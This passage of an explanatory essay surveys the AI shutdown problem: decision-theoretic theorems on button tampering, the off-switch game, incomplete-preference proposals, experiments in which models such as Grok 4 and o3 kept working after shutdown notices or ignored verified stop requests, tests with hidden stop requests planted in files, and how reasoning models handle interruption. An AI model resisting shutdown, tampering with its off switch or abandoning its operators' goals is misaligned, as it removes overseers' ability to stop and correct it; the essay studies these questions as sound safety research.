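- It doesn't care about tampering in itself. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind swapping some chance of one for the same chance of the other.
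- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

An agent like this will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers to keep running then has a 50, 90 or 10 percent chance of doing so, respectively. By the last condition, it tries to prevent a press, because that gives it the 90 percent chance.

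The first theorem has no effect on an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed, so Thornley's second theorem concerns how common such agents could be. An agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long one, and discover zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short run, because it prefers three in a long run to two in a long run. Each short-run outcome can therefore tie with at most one long-run outcome. Of the 36 possible pairs, at most six are ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more. Any of these preferences could give it a reason to tamper with the button.

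This result assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

According to Thornley's third theorem, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept doing worse now so that it can influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. The time and energy that tampering takes away from the agent's work therefore won't always deter it. Patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful on long tasks.

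Thornley uses the conditions as a checklist, because a designer who wants a safe agent must make it break at least one of them. Most are poor candidates. For instance, an agent that doesn't think one step ahead wouldn't be much use. Training agents to dislike tampering is the natural choice, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident it had worked. Tampering is a complicated concept that includes disabling the button, making threats and copying oneself to another server. Developers also can't yet predict their systems' behaviour well enough to know that the aversion is strong and general enough. Soares and colleagues similarly worried that a penalty for blocking the button would push a capable agent to look for interference that the penalty didn't cover.

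### Why an uncertain agent might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reached a more hopeful result by giving the agent a different goal. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

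Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10:

- Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who knows the true value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot waits, and it has no reason to disable its off switch, because the switch lets the human correct the robot's mistakes. This depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence. If it regarded a shutdown as a random event, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

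The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 when the human errs 10 percent of the time and 2 at 40 percent, the same as acting alone. Above 40 percent, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

It also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act straight away | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
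|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler is more likely than the car to be wrong about what the car should do, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

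Their general model is more realistic about mistakes, which people make mainly when little is at stake. It also lets the robot's belief about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to the true value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess).

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if people overrode it at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the first term is larger. For that to happen, the robot must be unsure and the human's choices must reflect what matters.

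Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A deeper problem is that the table uses the robot's own confidence, which could be mistaken. A robot that is 99 percent sure and wrong will go ahead without asking, which is when people would most want to stop it. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals isn't enough. They described an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. Carey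 and Everitt argue more generally that an agent with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore the instructions that would have corrected it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that if the robot had another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, use that other way, and then decide for itself.

Researchers have since varied the game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't. Giving either one more information can make the AI defer more or less, so keeping people better informed does not reliably make it more deferential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) retains the original finding that an AI has less reason to defer when it is too sure of what people want and knows that they are irrational.

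### Does a request change what the agent wants?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that all this shows less than many people think. People often use shutdown arguments to answer the suggestion that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI. To do so, the arguments must show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and not just that agents sometimes resist shutdown.

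The informal argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, could count against staying on. The argument therefore needs a premise about all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them. It also needs to apply when a catastrophe is coming, which would itself get in the way of many goals. An agent would carry on anyway only if it cared very little about human welfare or cared much more about something else.

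Thorstad objects to Thornley's first theorem on the grounds that a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. In Thornley's setup, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. According to Thorstad, a request would change two things. First, it would be evidence that something is badly wrong, so an agent that cared about the outcome might now prefer to shut down, which is the reasoning behind the off-switch game. Second, tampering after a request means disobeying someone, which an agent that respects people's wishes would care about. Such an agent violates the third of Thornley's conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

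Thorstad also rejects a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. The more of these states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown. But Thorstad says the assumption doesn't fit current AI systems, which generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake.

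Thornley's side has a good answer to the point about conditional preferences, at least when the agent can expect a request. A dog that expects its owner to say "drop it" may eat faster or go behind a bush. An agent that would obey a shutdown request might likewise prefer never to receive one, and could disable the button or mislead its operators before anyone made a request. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires agents not to prevent shutdown requests, but the example of a dog obeying its owner illustrates only what happens after a request.

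The remaining dispute is over how likely training is to make agents care enough about people's wishes. Thornley points out that human preferences are complex, that developers know little about what goes on inside the systems they train, and that those systems often behave in ways nobody intended. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but compares this to having a dog that sometimes disobeys and still won't eat its owner. Thorstad thinks such disobedience is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

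Most people who use agents still need to know whether an agent will leave its stop trigger alone, even if Thorstad is right about catastrophes. The company with the file store wants its agent to stop when a lawyer calls, and the lawyer may not have time to explain why.

### What it costs to remove the preference

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to prefer one trajectory to another only if both are the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four if both runs ended at the same time, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

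This lack of preference has to be what philosophers call a preferential gap, not indifference. An indifferent agent would start to prefer the long run as soon as it offered one extra fact, but an agent with a preferential gap wouldn't, much as someone torn between two very different careers might still be torn if one paid slightly more. Without a preference about when it shuts down, the agent has no reason to try to control the button.

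Cullen and colleagues trained agents to choose randomly between short and long runs. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can extend their run by reaching a button. Thorstad objects that this random choice carries a high safety tax, meaning the agent gives up a lot of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose the best short run collects one coin and the best long run collects 100. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets 100 coins, while an agent that picks each length half the time gets 50.5 on average.

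Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss. They divide the coins an agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so the second agent gets a perfect score: 0.5 × (1/1) + 0.5 × (100/100) = 1. Thorstad acknowledges that they know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thornley argues that agents of this kind can be both shutdownable and useful, because they still have every reason to do well for however long they run. The training should also be easy to add, since *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an online essay about the same idea, describes it as a small change to the usual process.

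How much the tax matters depends on how often an agent needs to decide how long it runs. The tax would be close to zero for the file-store agent, because the company decides when the job ends. It could be much higher for an agent that is supposed to keep a service going for months and should move itself to another server before its current one fails. However, the 99 extra coins in the example are also what an ordinary agent would lose by letting someone shut it down early. To get those coins and still have a cooperative agent, a developer would need the conditional preference Thorstad describes, in which the agent values running longer until someone asks it to stop, and doesn't try to avoid the request. Thornley's proposal is for people who doubt they could train that preference reliably.

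The two approaches may also be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the uncertainty of the off-switch game with incomplete preferences. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human whose preferences it has to learn.

### Experiments with language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of whether language models leave a shutdown mechanism alone. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

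In those runs, nobody had told the models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the resistance rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 percent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

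In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same kind of situation and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. According to Thorstad, they strengthened the shutdown instruction and told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next task. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there even when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. Models with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in that case.

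The reanalysis is good evidence against a survival drive in those models, but much weaker evidence against the argument from Soares and Thornley, which never relied on such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown because it is trying to finish some maths problems is doing what Russell's coffee-fetching robot would do. The clearer instructions show that one or two sentences can give a model an overriding reason to accept shutdown. But someone has to write those sentences, and the model has to retain them. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to wait when its working text grew too long.

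Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer too much from Schlatter and colleagues' results. The models weren't causing any harm by continuing, the results come from one study of one task, and most of the resistance that occurred despite an instruction to comply came from one model, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. These are fair objections to using the study as evidence about catastrophes. Still, Grok 4 resisted in 72 percent of runs that included a request to comply, which counts against the idea that asking is enough.

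Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models in October 2026. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and looked at what each model did next. In the main runs, a model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They also ran an earlier version without signatures, and a third test that hid a shutdown request in a file or search result, where a stranger could have put it. In the third test, the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, were:

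| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

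Some apparent resistance to stop requests is probably caution about who is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of the requests it could verify, and it stopped for only one of the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so an attacker could halt it by leaving a note in a file. Signatures give a model a way to obey real stop requests without being easy to fool.

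Caution doesn't explain everything, though. In recordings of real developers' work, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The most common reason models gave in those recordings was that the task came first. Some treated a request to stop as a reason to hurry. When told that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, failures rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent near the end, as models more often said that they had nearly finished. The failure rates are low, but the stated reasons fit the theory that an agent resists shutdown when it would interfere with its goal. (Another language model sorted the reasons into categories, and what a model writes may not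 be what caused its behaviour.)

These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, while much of the theory is about whether an agent would prevent the request from arriving. An agent that manipulated its operators into never asking would get a perfect score. To test for such interference, Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, as Schlatter and colleagues did, so that the agent can tamper with it.

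## Interrupting a chain of reasoning before it ends

An agent that is willing to stop can still miss a request to stop because it is busy with something else. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took up this problem for human beings in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He assumed that the brain is a serial processor, which can do only a few things at a time, and that a hierarchy of goals directs it. One of his examples was a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street: step with the left foot, step with the right, repeat to the end of the block, cross the intersection, and start again unless this is the 1400 block. Someone who followed this program strictly would not respond to an oncoming car until they reached the 1400 block.

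Simon argued that putting new goals on a waiting list works only in a mild environment. If some needs have deadlines, a serial processor needs an interrupt system, which has two requirements:

- Something must check almost continuously for conditions that call for an interruption. It can run in parallel with the main task, or share a processor with it by switching back and forth very quickly.
- The checking process must be able to set the main program aside. The processor can then abandon that program, or resume it once the urgent need has passed.

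Simon thought that emotion serves as the interruption mechanism in people. A sudden loud noise, for example, replaces a person's current goals with new ones. But if the noise continues, it also interrupts the person's response to it, so they never do anything organised. Practice makes interruptions less necessary. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled one can talk while steering.

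Language models usually can't check continuously for new messages while they reason. A model receives a new message only when the software running it stops the reasoning and adds the message to its text. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) changed how existing models handle the positions of words, so that the models could think, listen and write at the same time without extra training. This cut the wait before a model began to reply from minutes to five seconds or less.

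### Anytime and contract algorithms

Setting a program aside can waste the work it has already done. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, looked for programs that avoid this. They imagined a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone hidden behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the time the robot has for each one varies. The longer it analyses its image of an object, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

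They coined the term anytime algorithm for a procedure with three properties:

- A computer can suspend and resume it at almost no cost.
- It returns some answer whenever it stops.
- Its answers improve in a well-behaved way the longer it runs.

Other procedures produce nothing until a fixed time has passed, so a robot that has to act sooner must use a default reaction. A single-pass planner has this limitation while it is planning. If the file-store agent needs ten minutes to list the files to delete and someone stops it after nine, it has no list. An anytime version might have a short list of obvious duplicates after one minute and keep adding to it.

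A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance. Given eight minutes, it might choose how closely to compare the files so that it finishes on time, but it may have no result after seven. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, so it is useful to be able to convert them into interruptible ones.

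The standard conversion, which Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 1991, is to run the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling its time on each run. The agent spends one minute on a plan, then two minutes on a new one, then four, then eight. If someone interrupts, it returns the result of the longest run it has finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the agent has spent the time but doesn't have the result:

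| Length of current run | When it ends | Longest finished run just before then | Elapsed time ÷ longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.75 |
| 16 minutes | 31 minutes | 8 minutes | 3.875 |

A run of length 2ᵏ ends at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and the run before it had length 2ᵏ⁻¹. Dividing the end time by the length of the earlier run gives 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. So an interrupted agent may have a result that it could have produced in about a quarter of the time if it had known the deadline. Researchers call this worst-case figure the acceleration ratio, because a computer four times as fast would make up the loss.

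Doubling the run length each time gives the lowest ratio of any constant growth factor. If each run is c times as long as the previous one, the ratio approaches c²/(c − 1), which is 4.5 for c = 1.5, 4 for c = 2 and 4.5 for c = 3. With slower growth, the agent spends too much time on short runs, and with faster growth, it waits too long for the next result.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best possible sequence, and no irregular one beats 4 either. An inequality in Bernstein and colleagues' paper shows why. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times at which the runs end, and let R be the acceleration ratio. Just before run k + 2 ends, the longest finished run is run k + 1, which lasted Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ. Therefore

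Tₖ₊₂ ≤ R × (Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ).

Let P = Tₖ₊₁/Tₖ be the factor by which total time grows from one run to the next. Dividing both sides by Tₖ₊₁ shows that the next growth factor can be at most R(1 − 1/P). If R is less than 4, this bound is smaller than P for every possible P, so the growth factor must keep falling. Total time never shrinks, so the factor can't fall below 1 and would have to approach a limit. But the bound would be smaller than P at that limit too, so no such limit can exist. A ratio below 4 is therefore impossible on one processor.

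Several processors can do better by taking turns to start runs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best ratio for m processors is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m.

With two processors, each run should be about 1.73 times as long as the one before. The ratio tends to 1 as processors are added, but the total amount of computing rises:

| Processors | Best acceleration ratio | Total processor time per minute of the run returned, at worst |
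|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.0 minutes |
| 2 | 2.60 | 5.2 minutes |
| 3 | 2.12 | 6.3 minutes |
| 10 | 1.40 | 14.0 minutes |
| 100 | 1.06 | 106 minutes |

The factor of 4 applies to an agent that starts from scratch each time and doesn't know when it will be interrupted. An agent could lose less if it kept notes between runs or knew roughly when the interruption would come.

The factor also measures the overhead of always having a usable answer, and an operator who interrupts may not want one. When the company's lawyer calls to stop the deletions, the operator can discard the unfinished plan. A partial answer matters when doing nothing is also harmful, as it would be for a self-driving car that has to choose a lane.

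### What happens when reasoning models have to stop

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Since that working builds up gradually, the model might behave like an anytime algorithm even though nobody designed it to. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500), the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. One of their models took more than six minutes on an average programming problem, long enough for someone to want to interrupt it.

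The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, all of which anyone can download. The researchers also tested larger and smaller models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron. They first let each model finish a problem to measure the length of its reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off at points from 10 to 90 percent of that length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

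Researchers have used three kinds of interruption. A hard stop ends the reasoning and forces the model to answer. With a request to hurry, the model can keep reasoning but should answer as soon as possible. An update changes the problem the model is working on.

After hard stops, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, with accuracy generally rising the later the stop came. Magistral was a partial exception, since it sometimes did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish.

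However, the models often kept reasoning after the stop, in the space meant for the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. On the harder problems, it made answers up to ten times as long as usual. Forcing the models to begin the final answer immediately made the maths answers shorter but less accurate. It made little difference in programming, because the models put their reasoning in code comments. One program contains dozens of lines of comments in which the model tries out conditions, rejects them and writes that it is stuck.

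The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it gave Caroline's age as 12, then wrote out an explanation and arrived at 24. In an agent, the software might have acted on the 12 before the model reached the right answer.

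Leakage also means that closing the reasoning section doesn't reliably stop the computation. An operator who needs it to stop at once should stop text generation altogether. A person or program monitoring the model's reasoning needs to read its answers and code comments too.

### Hurrying and changing the problem

Requests to hurry made Qwen3 and GPT-OSS write less, but barely affected Magistral. Accuracy stayed about the same on the easier problems but fell by up to 30 percent on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Up to 80 percent of that loss came from what the researchers call panic, when a model abandons its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. They counted a model as panicking if it closed its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the space it had left. This rule matched human judgement in 90 percent of a sample of 50 cases.

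GPT-OSS-20B was the most prone to panic of the main models:

| How far through its reasoning the request came | Panic rate on AIME | Panic rate on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The larger GPT-OSS model panicked more often, in 52.8 percent of cases for the 120B version compared with 30.7 percent for the 20B version. Chain of Draft, a prompting method that gets models to reason in short notes, also raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME from 3.8 to 13.1 percent when the request came 30 percent of the way through. Very late requests could also make the output longer, since some models wrote more in response than they would have needed to finish.

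An impatient operator could therefore make an agent less safe. If the file-store agent is checking which folders are shortcuts when the operator tells it to hurry, it may skip the rest of the check and start deleting. Stopping the agent before it deletes anything would be safer.

Updates caused the largest losses. The researchers had GPT-5 alter each problem, then wrote an update that changed it back. One original problem gives a triangle two sides of 8 units and a third side of any whole-number length, and asks for the greatest possible perimeter, which is 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. The altered version has two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length, and asks for the least perimeter, which is 10 + 10 + 2 = 22. A model that ignores the update will get the wrong answer. The researchers also checked that the models weren't remembering answers to well-known problems. Given only the altered versions,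 the models almost never produced the original answers.

Performance dropped by up to 60 percent when updates came late in the reasoning. In about 80 percent of the errors after updates, the models questioned whether the update was right and carried on with the original problem, even though they had instructions to expect updates. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. It was more common in maths than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS.

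The researchers repaired much of the damage by adding a few sentences after the update, written as the model's own thoughts, which stated that the update came from the user and that the model had verified this. This "prompt guidance" removed the losses on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced them on AIME and LiveCodeBench, although Qwen3 remained unreliable at programming. A paraphrase of the sentences worked about as well. In most cases, continuing with guidance took less computation than starting again. Sending the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than guidance, but better than inserting it with no explanation.

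Nobody has verified the update, although the guidance states that the model has. Anyone else who can write into the model's reasoning could add the same sentences to a false update. The digital signatures that Biyani and colleagues tested for stop requests would be a better basis for trust.

Doubt can also help a model recover from interference with its reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models expressed doubt more often straight after researchers tampered with their reasoning, especially when the tampering was neutral or hostile. The rate returned to normal within about five sentences. Larger models responded more consistently. Training a model never to doubt inserted text would make it better at accepting its operators' corrections but worse at recovering from someone else's interference.

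Wu and colleagues couldn't run these tests on closed models because the companies that sell access to them don't let outsiders read and edit the reasoning in progress. Instead, they turned off the built-in reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and asked it to write its thinking and its answer in separate parts of an ordinary reply. All three problems appeared again, but the model was much less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves normally.

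Researchers can interrupt closed models between actions instead. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, the web-browsing agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 did best when users changed their requests late, apparently because it could keep most of its earlier work and repair the rest. Smaller Claude models and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with early changes. By the time a user makes a late change, an agent has already filled in forms and clicked buttons, so it has to correct what it did on the website as well as its plan.

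Some agents also treat input as an interruption when it isn't one. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents, users sometimes said "mm-hm" while the agent was talking, and the right response was to carry on from the same point. OpenAI's models did so only 7 to 31 percent of the time, and otherwise tended to start again, comment on the "mm-hm" or say something new. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 62 percent of the time.

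### Training models to be interrupted

Wu and colleagues proposed no training method, but others have trained models to cope with hard stops. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes AnytimeReasoner, a system that cuts off a model's reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens during training (a token is a word or part of a word). A separately trained policy turns each fragment into an answer, and the model's reward depends on how good the answers are at all four points. If the points count equally, a model that has the right answer by 2,000 tokens scores 1, while one that needs 7,000 scores 0.25.

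Answers are limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for leakage. The model can't influence when the cut-offs come, so the training gives it no reason to try to avoid them, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's robot stayed indoors to avoid interruptions.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises AnytimeReasoner for drawing its cut-offs from a fixed distribution and for judging the results at each cut-off separately. It proposes a curriculum of token budgets instead. Both methods train models to handle running out of time, but not being asked to hurry or being told that the problem has changed. Wu and colleagues suggest training on simulated interruptions of all three kinds, rewarding correct answers and penalising leakage, panic and self-doubt.

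### Stopping without being told

A model can also have its own rule for when to stop reasoning. Simon listed four reasons a program might stop by itself: it has reached its goal, it has done well enough, it has run out of time, or its attempts have failed.

Most work on interrupting language models concerns the second reason, because reasoning takes a lot of time and compute. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that reads a model's intermediate answers and cancels the remaining reasoning once it accepts one. Over 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The controller accepted a wrong answer 25 times, but in 23 of those cases the model would still have been wrong if it had continued.

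*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer may end with a wrong one, although several methods for stopping early assume that this doesn't happen. The mathematics of contract algorithms makes the same assumption when it treats the longest finished run as the best.

The savings also depend on what researchers count. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed limit on reasoning. In two of its tests, including the response a model writes after its reasoning changed the better method from the fixed limit to the learned rule. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize the usual graphs of accuracy against reasoning length for leaving out any reasoning that leaks into the answer.

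*InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to interrupt its own reasoning, summarise it so far and continue from the summary. In tests before reinforcement learning, interrupting at fixed or random points instead of letting the model choose when to stop lowered AIME scores by one or two percentage points, but slightly raised scores on an easier maths competition. These scores don't measure whether the summaries preserve the operator's instructions, which matters more for control, as Summer Yue's case showed.

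### Stepping back

An agent whose approach has failed needs to do more than stop. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, use the term "stepping back" for abandoning a strategy that isn't working and returning to the goal behind it. They picture an agent's plans as a stack, with general goals at the top and specific methods at the bottom. The file-store agent's stack might be:

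1. Do what the company wants.
2. Tidy the file store.
3. Find duplicate files.
4. Compare the files' names.

If the agent finds two different contracts both called "final", it should drop the fourth item, go back to the third and compare the files' contents instead.

Lucassen and colleagues propose the rule that an agent should step back whenever rebuilding its plan from some level of the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back sooner wastes time arriving at the same plan again, while one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it will abandon. Rebuilding the whole stack before every action would be too slow, so they expect agents to follow the rule only approximately, but more closely as they become more capable.

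The rule is dangerous because it also applies to the goal at the top of the stack. Suppose training has made the agent follow the company's wishes, but it would give up that goal if it ever examined it. Examining the goal would then change what the agent does next, so the agent should examine it under the rule. An agent that followed the rule exactly would therefore abandon the goal that kept it aligned with its developers' intentions. This can happen only if the agent steps back when the rule says to and its alignment is too unstable to survive its own scrutiny. A single-pass planner would avoid the problem because it never reconsiders anything, but it would also keep comparing names after finding the two contracts.

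Lucassen and colleagues tested OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if they had to. They interrupted the reasoning at intervals to ask whether the model should switch, then compared its answers with the point where it actually switched. A model that followed the rule perfectly would recommend switching only when it switched.

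The equations were supposed to be impossible to factor, but in a sample transcript in the paper, a model correctly factors 5x² − 50x + 125 as 5(x − 5)² and then switches to the quadratic formula anyway. Factoring hadn't failed, so not every change of method in the data counts as stepping back in the intended sense.

A second experiment tested four models on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, as a simple measure of how well they adapt their plans. A third tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for cycles in their preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and measured how strongly reflection pushed the models towards stable preferences. The researchers concluded that larger and more capable models followed the rule for stepping back more closely and had less stable preferences. But two models are too few to establish a trend in preferences, and neither worked as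 an agent on long tasks.

People seem to be a counterexample to the argument. They step back from small failures many times a day, such as when they can't find a light switch and use their phone as a torch, but many seldom question their larger goals. If AI agents were similar, they could do useful research without re-examining their loyalty to their operators. One answer is that people usually step back after something fails, and most people's life plans don't fail often or obviously enough to prompt this. An agent working on very hard problems would fail much more often, sometimes completely, so it would have more occasions to question its highest-level goals.

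### Fast recovery from recent mistakes only

One proposed safeguard is to control how quickly an agent notices different kinds of mistakes. Developers could measure how long the agent takes on average to notice a mistake at each level of the stack. They could then give it practice tasks with an explicit stack and deliberate mistakes only near the bottom, so that it learns to recover quickly from a bad command or a poor choice of method. They would treat fast recovery from mistakes near the top as a dangerous capability and avoid training it.

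The objection is that this would limit the agent to moderately hard problems. Difficult research often goes wrong because it starts from a wrong assumption, and an agent that is slow to notice such mistakes is at a severe disadvantage.

The reply is that an agent can be slow to correct old mistakes if it corrects recent ones quickly enough. It would sometimes get stuck, and its operators would restart it and accept the lost time as a safety tax. Developers could also let an agent step back further when a task requires it, and block only the reconsideration that threatens its alignment. More frequent failures would mean more attempts to block, but they wouldn't defeat the approach unless the agent put increasing effort into getting around the blocks or the blocks made it useless.

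The reply works better for research than for the file store. A research agent stuck on a bad assumption mostly wastes time, and someone will eventually notice that it isn't making progress. An agent that assumes at the start that every folder contains its own files will seem to be progressing well while it deletes the live contracts. That assumption is high in the stack, so an agent trained only on recent mistakes would be slow to question it, even though questioning it doesn't threaten the agent's alignment. Developers would need to distinguish old assumptions about the task from the goal of serving the operators, and they can't do that by measuring distance from the bottom of the stack.

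## The dispute over whether several AIs are safer than one

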